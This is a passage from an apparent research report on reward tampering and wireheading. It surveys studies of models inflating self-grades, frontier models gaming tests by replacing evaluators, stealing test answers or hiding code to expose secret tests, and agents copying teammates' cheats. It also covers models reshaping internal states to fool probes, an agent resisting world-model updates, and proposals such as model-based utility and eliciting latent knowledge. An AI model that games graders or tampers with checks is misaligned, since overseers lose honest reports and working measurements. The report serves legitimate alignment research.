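The simplest way to give a model control of its reward is to let it choose the number. Africa and Ting did this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. They first proved a small result about when an agent should prefer tampering. Suppose one action always produces the maximum reward of 1, while honest work produces at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step the agent has to wait. An agent that always tampers collects $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does the best it can collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

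$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0,$$

so tampering wins however far ahead the agent looks.

For the experiment, they trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, "accuracy" meant overlap with a reference summary. Each task had three versions:

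- In *Control*, the model gave an answer and an outside measure of accuracy set the reward.
- In *Honest*, the model gave an answer and then graded it from 0 to 1, but the outside measure still set the reward.
- In *Selfgrade*, the model went through the same two steps with the same prompt, and its grade was the reward.

Training ran for 500 rounds over 100 examples. On summaries, Llama's reward and accuracy were both about 0.20 in Control. In Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In Selfgrade, this inflation was about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews, where right answers are clearer. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but got about three-quarters of the answers right.

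Small models overrate their own summaries, and control of the reward made this worse. In the Honest version, where high grades earned nothing, inflation on summaries was already about 0.55, more than half of what it was when the models controlled the reward. On arithmetic and film reviews, inflation in the Honest version was close to zero or negative.

In this report's terms, Selfgrade produced input tampering. The rule that reward equals the grade never changed, but the grade gave it false information about the answer. The tampering did not require the model to want reward, or even to know that its grade was the reward. The training method, REINFORCE, adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ after each round in proportion to

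$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta\left[\log p(y) + \log p(g \mid y)\right],$$

where $y$ is the answer, $g$ the grade and $b$ a running average of past rewards. An above-average reward makes both the answer and the grade more likely in future. In Selfgrade, $R$ is simply $g$, so a high grade strengthens itself along with whatever answer came before it. Nothing in the reward distinguishes a good summary from a bad one, so there was no reason for accuracy to improve. The model needed only to acquire a habit of writing high numbers.

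Africa and Ting could have tested whether the trained model's grading was more than a habit by telling it that low grades would now earn reward and checking whether its grades fell, but they did not try this. They warn that a model with more awareness of its situation might inflate grades that have no effect on reward, to influence whether people deploy it.

A tampering action can also disrupt training without becoming a habit. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes small agents that learned a task with the help of an extra reward signal. When the agents also had an action that reset this signal, only 4 of 20 training runs solved the task, down from 20 of 20. This is probably input tampering. But near the end of training the agents used the action on only 7.9 percent of steps, compared with 14.3 percent for an agent choosing at random. They had used it more than that early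 on, so the action may have disrupted training by drawing them away from the task before they had learned it.

### Cheating by frontier models

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of advanced AI models, found more elaborate cheating in OpenAI's o3, and the examples in its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) belong to different categories. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and wrote one that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated. This is gaming, because the scorer received a correct answer. The program also disabled the synchronisation that the scorer needed to time the work, so it appeared to take almost no time. This is closer to input tampering. In a programming contest, o3 replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success, which is equivalent to reward-function tampering.

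How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR detected cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the difference may be because RE-Bench lets the model see the whole scoring function, which makes it easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea of cheating. Another possible reason is that RE-Bench tasks are harder.

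Asking o3 not to cheat had little effect on one RE-Bench task. It planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended, and 70 percent when it said the work would help Alzheimer's research. With 20 runs for each prompt, these differences could easily be chance. Misunderstanding what the user wanted does not seem to explain the plans to cheat. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

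METR says its tests give the model no reward. It takes o3's cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat for reward during training and carried this over to similar tasks.

Newer models cheat too. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The cheating made Sol's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For Sol, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* puts this at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. According to Rogero, METR also found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts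 at an early version of MirrorCode, a difficult programming test, often by trying to steal the grading material.

Stealing a test or its answers is gaming in the terms used here, because the scorer stays intact and receives a genuine solution. Rogero also describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. If they were after answers, this series of cyberattacks on outside organisations counts as gaming, even though it is more serious than some tampering, such as a small model giving itself full marks for a bad summary.

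### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's tendency to cheat can also change while the model itself stays the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to edit the tests or write code that singled out particular test inputs, and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated by making the faulty test pass anyway, typically with code that returned the wrong answer.

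Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

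This was gaming for the most part, since the tests usually stayed as they were and checked the code correctly. It was also cheating without reward, by released models whose training was over. Vaid proposes that an accepted cheat works as permission, and also that it shows the agent a method. Two results from the study make it unlikely that the agents were only trying to get their work accepted:

- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats also cheated.
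- Adding a note that the test was known to be faulty cut the cheating rate from 86 to 44 percent in GPT-4.1, though only from 95 to 81 percent in gpt-5.6-luna. The note did not change what would pass the test.

Agents still cheated more often when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading one sentence that said this, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence. This fits an agent that wants acceptance and has just learned how to get it, but it fits Vaid's explanation about permission equally well.

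Cheating did not always carry over to the next problem. When the same agents moved to a new problem within one conversation, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of the comparison group. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

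Cheating spread in a team of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The text of the theorem stayed the same, so the checker did not detect the change. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. This is closer to input tampering than anything in Vaid's experiments, because the agent changed what the checker's input meant.

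### Turner's objection

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which Cohen's interviewers had cited, argues that a system trained by reward need not value reward, because reward works by strengthening the computations that led to it. A robot rewarded for eating pizza may come to value pizza. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably prefers reward without pizza to pizza without reward. The essay is about methods such as REINFORCE, which strengthen successful behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the world.

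In a later post, Turner argues that the cheating seen in 2025 does not refute this. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but this doesn't show that it would rather have a high reward number than a passed test. Turner also takes Denison's experiment as support, since the models could edit their reward and almost never did.

But Turner has withdrawn one of the original arguments, that a desire for reward would have to form early in training, before a system had a concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce reward optimizers spontaneously, but considers them more likely than in 2022, partly because the text may also include claims that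 clever AIs always seek reward.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* thinks that o3 wants to "solve the task", but that its idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people meant. Such a model would tamper with test code but might not try to overwrite the reward number itself. Another commenter doubts that the difference matters much in practice, because few models will ever have the chance to overwrite that number. A third replies that it matters for defence, because if a model wants reward itself, protecting the reward function becomes more important and the worry that training gave the model some other goal becomes less important.

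Others dispute Turner's starting point. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods. A method that does no planning can still train a network that plans, which is one reason to doubt Turner's restriction to simple methods.

A model can game its reward without planning to, or even knowing that it has one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on a learned reward and added a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The penalty had led training to move the model towards another feature that the reward favoured.

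The rival explanations make different predictions about a model that has learned to pass tests dishonestly:

| Situation | It pursues the reward signal | It pursues passed tests | It repeats a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that a different test now decides the reward | Targets the new test | Targets the new test if it now sees that as the task | Repeats the old trick |
| It can set the reward number while the tests still fail | Sets the number | Makes the tests pass | Repeats the old trick |
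| It learns that there is no reward to earn | Stops cheating for reward | Still makes the tests pass | Repeats the old trick |

METR's tests had no reward, as in the last row, but a model may believe there is a reward to earn if a test resembles training. An experimenter therefore has to change what the model believes to tell the explanations apart.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

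Højmark and colleagues, working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with four versions of o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. None had received safety training. They made pairs of copies of each version and trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the documents for one copy in each pair, the automatic grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. No document described how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

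The conflict between grader and leadership is essential. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might have copied the grader's style on the assumption that its users liked it too. With the conflict in place, the researchers could measure

$$p(\text{style A} \mid \text{grader wants A, leadership wants B}) - p(\text{style A} \mid \text{grader wants B, leadership wants A}).$$

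A positive difference means the model tends to follow the grader. Other versions of the comparison replaced the leadership with users or an invented European law. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models followed the grader more as training went on, while their choices between the other authorities changed much less.

The more serious test measured honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then could finish its task only by breaking that promise. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. In the late version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 87 percent of the time and the second 9 percent. In the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In one transcript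 the researchers selected as an example, the model's reasoning included the question, "Would grader mark that as a pass?"

The late version already broke promises at a rate close to 87 percent before it read any invented documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. It largely stopped breaking promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A model with a fixed habit of breaking promises would not have responded to this information, and a model devoted to its developers' wishes would have responded in the opposite way.

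Redwood's two test-editing models also became more sensitive to the grader. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that had learned to edit tests, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit tests.

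The method is limited because training on invented documents may change more than the intended belief. The o3 results also come from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known authority. The method usually identified that authority, but on three of four sets of tasks it failed to show that a model trained to please users preferred users to the grader.

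Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from inside Anthropic's models, reported in the company's 2026 system cards, which are published documents describing a model's behaviour and risks. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes where it never mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

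These results are the best evidence against the view that trained models only repeat rewarded habits, but they do not show that the models want the reward signal itself. A model that wants the grader's approval has reason to deceive the grader but not to overwrite the reward number. The same is true of an AI in the apricot room that values the belief of the person with the button. Højmark and colleagues also do not try to determine whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals.

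To count as a reward optimizer under Turner's criteria, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would have to choose getting reward over finishing its task more than 70 percent of the time, in varied settings, when it could have only one of them. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. The late version of o3 does not qualify, because it broke its promises in order to finish its task. Redwood's models interfered with the tests that determined their reward, but nobody has reported making them choose between reward and a finished task. An experimenter could let them either edit the tests for full reward and leave the program broken, or repair the program and receive no reward.

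## Values computed from the AI's model of the world

A model can prefer a repaired program to a passed test only if its values refer to the program itself. Soon after Ring and Orseau described the delusion box, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed a way to give agents such values (*Model-based Utility Functions*, 2012). He took the idea from how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs, and he judges how they are doing from his mental picture of the world, which he keeps accurate by looking and listening. A film about unhappy dogs would not change his judgment, because he knows it is make-believe.

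### The two steps

In the first step, the agent infers a model of its environment from its history, $h$, which contains everything it has observed and done. Each candidate model, $q$, is a program that may include random events. The agent chooses the one that maximises

$$P(h \mid q)\cdot 2^{-|q|}.$$

$P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would have produced the agent's observations in response to its actions, and $|q|$ is the length of the program $q$. The agent therefore favors a short model that fits its experience.

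In the second step, the agent computes utility from the states of that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z).$$

Here $z$ is a sequence of hidden states that the model could have gone through, $P(z \mid h, q)$ is the probability of that sequence given the history, and $u_q(h,z)$ is how good things are if that sequence happened. The sum runs over all such sequences. If an agent values an apricot on a plate at 1 and an empty plate at 0, and its history makes it 90 percent sure of the apricot, the formula gives 0.9.

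The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to a particular part of the model. They write a description instead, such as a person's name and photograph, and the agent looks for something in its model that matches the description.

### A world with three hidden variables

Hibbard's first example is a world made of three true-or-false variables that change at every step:

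$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} \;\;(\text{with probability } 0.99), \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is true". In the remaining 1 percent of cases, $s$ takes the opposite value. The other two rules only copy values, so $r$ is the value $s$ had one step ago, and $v$ is the value $s$ had two steps ago.

The agent can see $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It cannot affect any of the three variables, but it can overwrite what it sees with any values it likes, which gives it a simple delusion box. At each step it makes a guess, and it gets a utility of 1 if the guess matches $r$.

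During a training period, the agent can discover that something is hidden. Its observations repeat every seven steps, but two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to keep track of a cycle that long. If the agent overwrites its view for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually continues as if it had not been interrupted, so something outside the agent's view must be keeping count. Trying out the delusion box therefore helps the agent learn that there is a world behind it. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

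After training, the agent could still blind itself by overwriting its view. The table shows its chance of guessing correctly at each step after it last looked.

| Steps since the last look | What the agent has to know | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The value of $s$ it has just seen | 1 |
| 2 | A value of $s$ predicted from values it saw | 0.99 |
| 3 | A value of $s$ predicted from values it saw | 0.99 |
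| 4 | A value of $s$ predicted partly from an earlier prediction | 0.9802 |
| 5 | A value of $s$ predicted from two earlier predictions | 0.9706 |

The fourth figure is $0.99^2 + 0.01^2$, because the guess is correct if the rule for $s$ held both times or failed both times. The chance then falls towards 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Hibbard (2015) says in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent that keeps watching is right 99 percent of the time, but under his equations it is right every time, because $r$ copies something the agent saw one step earlier.

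The agent therefore leaves its view alone. Its motive for doing so is weak, because looking away for one step lowers its chance of a match by only 0.01, and only once. That motive is enough here because the agent gains nothing by using the box. An agent that could gain slightly more than it lost by looking away for a step would do so.

In the second example, the agent values a variable it can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent tries to predict it one step ahead. The agent is certain to be right on three of every four predictions and has a 50% chance on the other, so its average score is $(1+1+1+0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it permanently overwrites what it sees, the average falls to 0.5.

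For comparison, Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker has observation-anchored values. It would use the same box to raise its score from 0.875 to 1, because it only has to predict what it sees.

### Why fooling itself does not help

Hibbard explains both results by saying that the agent has to estimate hidden variables accurately to choose good actions, so it keeps observing. This explanation applies only where better information leads to better actions. For example, an agent that has already delivered its apricot might have no further use for the camera.

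There is a second reason, which does not depend on needing information. Suppose an agent uses one fixed model, $q$, both to predict its future and to interpret it. By the ordinary rules of probability,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \text{plan}, q)\; P(z \mid h, q) = P(z \mid \text{plan}, q).$$

The left side is the average of the probabilities the agent would assign to $z$ after each history its plan might lead to. The right side is the probability that $z$ happens if the agent follows the plan. Because the two sides are equal, no plan can make the agent more confident, on average, that there is an apricot without making an apricot more likely. If the agent puts up a screen showing an apricot, its history includes that action, so the agent learns nothing about the plate from the image.

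The argument works only if the history includes the agent's actions. Hibbard makes the same point about his own examples, where an agent that ignored its actions could not account for having blinded itself. Ring and Orseau's results do not contradict Hibbard's, because they concern utility functions that depend only on observations.

### What Hibbard concedes

Hibbard says he has shown this by examples and has not proved it for a broad class of agents. The examples are also very simple. In them, the agent can hide the thing it values but can't change it, so they don't test cases where an agent could influence the person whose wishes it is meant to serve.

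Hibbard also concedes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world, where nothing happens by chance, would have no reason to keep observing, because it could already predict everything. He replies that the real universe involves chance. Even without that reply, the concession weakens his argument only a little, because an agent that can predict everything gains nothing from false observations and still knows how to do its task. An agent that wrongly believed its model was complete would be more worrying, since it might stop observing just before something happened that its model didn't predict.

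The description of what the agent should value is harder to get right. "The variable that is not observed" works in the first example because there is exactly one. The description would match nothing in a world with no hidden variable and would be ambiguous in a world with two. Hibbard says that if nothing matches, the agent may fail or may keep exploring for a match. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write usable descriptions, and leaves the matching to existing methods for recognising people and objects. He says designers who know nothing about the environment can't define values of this kind.

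Even a correct description is of little use in a bad model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) imagines mistaking a pistol on a table for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. He regards this as a more basic failure than wireheading, since an agent with a model that bad would do badly whatever its values were. That is true of the pistol example, but a bad model does more harm to cause-anchored values, because it can change what the agent is trying to achieve as well as how it tries to achieve it.

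There is also no known procedure for finding the best model, so real agents would have to use approximations and improve them over time. Improving the model changes the utility function, which is computed from it. In his 2015 book, Hibbard warns that an agent might therefore try to block improvements, because a future self with a more accurate utility function would do worse according to the current one. One of his remedies is to have a separate system learn the model without taking any actions, so that it has no plans that an improvement could disrupt.

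### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues analyse this conflict in their framework. They make the reward a function of the agent's beliefs instead of its observations, and write it as $R(B_t;\,\Theta^R)$. $B_t$ is the agent's *belief state*, a list of numbers that summarises what it has learned from its history. These numbers might be probabilities or the internal activity of a neural network. The agent's observations still matter, but only because they inform its beliefs about the world.

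The reward function has to match how the world model represents the world. Suppose a model represents 90 percent confidence that there is a diamond in the goal area as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and the reward is the first number. The designers then retrain the model, and the new version represents the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$. It may predict the world just as well, but the reward for being 90 percent sure of a diamond has dropped from 0.9 to 0.1, and the agent can now earn 0.9 by being 90 percent sure that there isn't one. An agent that used to deliver diamonds to the goal area will start keeping them out, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

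The same thing could happen in Hibbard's three-variable world. A model that stored the opposite of $r$ would predict every observation as well as one that stored $r$. "The variable that is not observed" would then refer to the opposite of $r$, and the agent would guess wrong at every step. Hibbard's agent avoids this only because the reversed model needs a longer program.

An agent that valued whatever its future world model reported would have a reason to install a model that always reported diamonds. Everitt and colleagues prevent this in the same way as they prevent tampering with the reward function: the agent judges its plans by the beliefs that its *present* model would form. What it then wants to do about changes to the model depends on how it plans:

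- A TI-considering agent, which takes into account that its later self may have different aims, may have a reason to preserve its world model. If the model changed but the reward function did not, its later self would pursue something else. It could also accept the new model and adjust the reward function to match, which would keep its aims the same.
- A TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if its present aims will govern all its future actions, has no reason to influence the model, provided it also plans as if it will learn nothing about the world from seeing later versions of the model.

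Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the world model is private, so that its contents affect the world only through the agent's actions.

Neither kind of agent makes retraining safe. The first may resist a change that would make its beliefs more accurate. The second will accept that change, but it will also accept a reversal of its values and then pursue the reversed values just as competently. Designers who want an agent that lets them improve its world model have to check the connection between the model and the reward function after every change.

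### Reading the beliefs correctly

Everitt and colleagues conclude that rewards based on beliefs solve the problem of input tampering only if the reward function correctly identifies from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. If it misclassifies some beliefs, the agent can earn reward by getting into those belief states, without being mistaken about anything. For example, the agent might know that the goal area is empty while the reward function classifies its belief as "diamond delivered".

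The beliefs also have to contain the relevant fact. In the grid with fake diamonds, the agent starts with a clear view and can clear it again later by adding one fake too many. Training a model to predict what the agent will see therefore encourages it to track where the real diamonds are. If no future observation could reveal a real diamond, this training would not encourage the model to represent one.

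A *probe* is a simple program trained to read a particular fact from a neural network's internal activity. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that fixed probes fitted to small language models fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 steps of further training the models. The information was still there, because converting the new internal states to the old ones restored the probes in all nine cases tested, including some where the old and new states came from separately trained models. Fitting the conversion took about 7,000 pairs of states and no labels for what the states meant. This suggests that designers who base an agent's reward on its beliefs could retrain its model and then repair how the reward reads those beliefs, as long as they do so before the agent acts on a misreading.

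Larger models that have finished their main training may be more stable. Tsatsos (2026) reports in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that probes for harmful requests kept working after developers turned four base models into chat or reasoning models. The internal direction that separated safe from unsafe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' scores on the main test changed by at most 0.027, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

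However, a stable probe can still detect the wrong thing. In a second test, the same probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of requests that sounded harmful but were not. They had partly learned to detect whether a request sounded harmful. A reward function with that fault would have the same weakness as a reward based on a camera image, even though its input comes from inside the agent.

A fixed reader of the AI's internal states can also be manipulated once it influences training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to produce internal states that a probe would classify as harmless. When they kept the probe fixed, training changed the internal states but did not remove the harmful behaviour. When they kept updating the probe, harmful behaviour fell substantially, but the models often reinterpreted harmful requests instead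 of refusing them. For example, one model responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a chicken fajita recipe for a "bomb dish".

### Carrying a goal into a new model

The reversed numbers are a simple case, because both models contain the same fact and differ only in how they represent it. A new model may divide up the world differently, so that nothing in it corresponds exactly to what the agent valued. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. He gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics and adopts a more accurate model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all,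 so it loses the definition of its goal.

De Blanc's solution is to translate the new model's states into the old model's. $U$ assigns a utility to each old state, and $\phi$ converts each new state into a probability for each old one, so $U \circ \phi$ gives a utility for each new state. He chooses $\phi$ and a conversion in the other direction so that each model simulates the other as accurately as possible.

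He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best conversion his program found matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second place with the old second place and the new fourth place with the old third place, and split the new middle place almost evenly between those two old places. The agent's new goal was therefore to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

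The answer is less obvious for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places from the left, which was also the second from the right. In the longer corridor these are different places, and de Blanc's conversion gives the one second from the right a utility of 1 and the one third from the left about 0.5. The agent would therefore go to the place second from the right. Its original goal doesn't determine whether that is correct, because its designers never had to choose between the two. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models.

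Values defined by observations avoid this problem because the agent's possible inputs stay the same when its theory of the world changes. De Blanc acknowledges this advantage but still rejects such values because the agent may manipulate its reward signal.

Some concepts may carry over from one model to another more reliably than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is certain to happen. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable must account for everything the observations have in common, so that once you know the variable, neither observation tells you anything more about the other. The first agent can be sure that its variable, $\Lambda$, can be worked out from the second agent's, whatever that turns out to be, exactly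 when either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

One direction of the proof is short. The second agent could use $X_1$ as its hidden variable, since $X_1$ accounts for everything it shares with $X_2$. The first agent's variable must then be a function of $X_1$ alone. By the same argument, it must also be a function of $X_2$ alone. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

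Temperature is one of their examples. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, any large enough part reveals the temperature of the rest, and the temperature explains everything that distant parts have in common. De Blanc's agent might therefore keep its goal after learning quantum physics if its designers had defined temperature by what distant parts of the gas share instead of by the movement of atoms.

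The theorem does not cover every change of model. It assumes that the two models agree about the observations in question, but the four-place and five-place corridor models predict different observations. It also shows only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it. And many hidden variables do not meet the theorem's conditions. For example, if a programmer mentions a wish in only one message, the agent can't recover it from anything else it observes, and the theorem does not guarantee that a different model of the world would represent that wish at all.

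## Teaching an AI which cause is meant

An AI with cause-anchored values has to identify which thing in the world its designers mean. Hibbard relied on a written description, which the agent would match to part of its model. Designers who can't describe a bridge precisely enough might show the AI labelled examples instead. But a label also has causes, since somebody looked at a situation, formed a belief about it and recorded a verdict. An AI can learn to value the situation, the belief or the recorded verdict.

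### Why more labels do not help

*Stable Pointers to Value II*, a 2018 essay by Abram Demski, describes a bridge-building system. If its classifier judges observations, the system can succeed by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Its designers can add examples of such videos and label them as failures, but they would have to think of every trick in advance, because the system keeps learning after they finish the classifier.

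If the classifier judges the world model's states instead, the system can reject a trick that none of the training examples covered, because its model represents a screen and no bridge. The designers can also retrain the classifier on the old examples whenever the world model changes.

But the world model also represents the people who labelled the examples, so the classifier could learn either of two concepts:

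- $B$: a bridge was built.
- $L$: the people training this system labelled this situation as bridge-building.

$L$ matches every label by definition, while $B$ matches only the labels that people got right. Suppose they label 1,000 situations and make 10 mistakes. $L$ gives the labels a probability of 1. $B$, with an allowance for random errors in 1 percent of cases, gives them a probability of

$$0.99^{990} \times 0.01^{10} \approx 5 \times 10^{-25}.$$

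A learner that, like Hibbard's, halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit of length would prefer $L$ unless $L$ were about 81 bits longer than $B$. If people make no mistakes, the two concepts fit equally well, so the learner's choice depends on its prior.

No further label can exclude $L$, because that would take a situation that people both labelled and did not label as bridge-building. For a classifier of observations, by contrast, a suitable negative example always exists, even if nobody thinks of it.

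It is unclear what a system that valued $L$ would do. One commenter on the essay expected it to create whatever most reliably made people apply the label, even if that overwhelmed their judgment. Another pointed out that a pattern of camera data is also a physical event, so the world model represents it too. The classifier could therefore learn to detect the model's representation of the camera image, which would bring back the problem with the video.

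On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes the general task as "pointing" an AI at a latent cause. He contrasts this with training an AI not to tamper with its reward signal, which might teach it only to avoid its own interference. If a stranger interfered with the reward button in the apricot room, Yudkowsky would have more confidence in an AI that had learned to value apricots.

### A diamond and a camera

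*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses the problem using an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A trained *predictor* takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted video, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, and the video would still look perfect.

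To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap. ARC would therefore like to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter on simple plans, where they are sure of the answers. Two different reporters would pass this training:

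- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when a plan would fool people. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". An AI that chose its plans using the human simulator's answers would have a reason to fake what the camera shows.

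The human simulator closely resembles $L$, but it also applies to situations that people have not labelled. ARC considers only plain questions like the one about the diamond, and counts an answer as a failure only if the AI clearly knows it is wrong. This sets aside disputes about what people value and what counts as knowledge.

### Three ways to train an honest reporter

ARC rejects a training method if it can find one plausible case where the method would fail. Christiano and colleagues test many proposals this way, and three of them show what makes the problem hard.

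In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer will get some of these cases wrong, because the operator knows about tricks the viewer missed. But the reporter could imitate an ideal viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would match the operator's labels every time and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

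The operator could use AI assistants to learn more physics. However, training adjusts a predictor in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not anyone could explain the result. Gaining the same knowledge in a form people understand might take far more computation, so the predictor could still model physics that the operator doesn't understand.

ARC also considers penalising complicated reporters. The penalty favours the direct translator when the predictor is small, because a human simulator has to model how people reason about the world, while a direct translator only has to find a few human concepts in the predictor. But a larger predictor can make translation more complicated without making people any harder to simulate. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the rule for recognising a diamond could be longer than a model of a human viewer.

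A third proposal uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor may work out what happens to the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, and a human simulator needs the video. The designers could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on later steps of the predictor's calculation, and for doing a lot of calculation itself.

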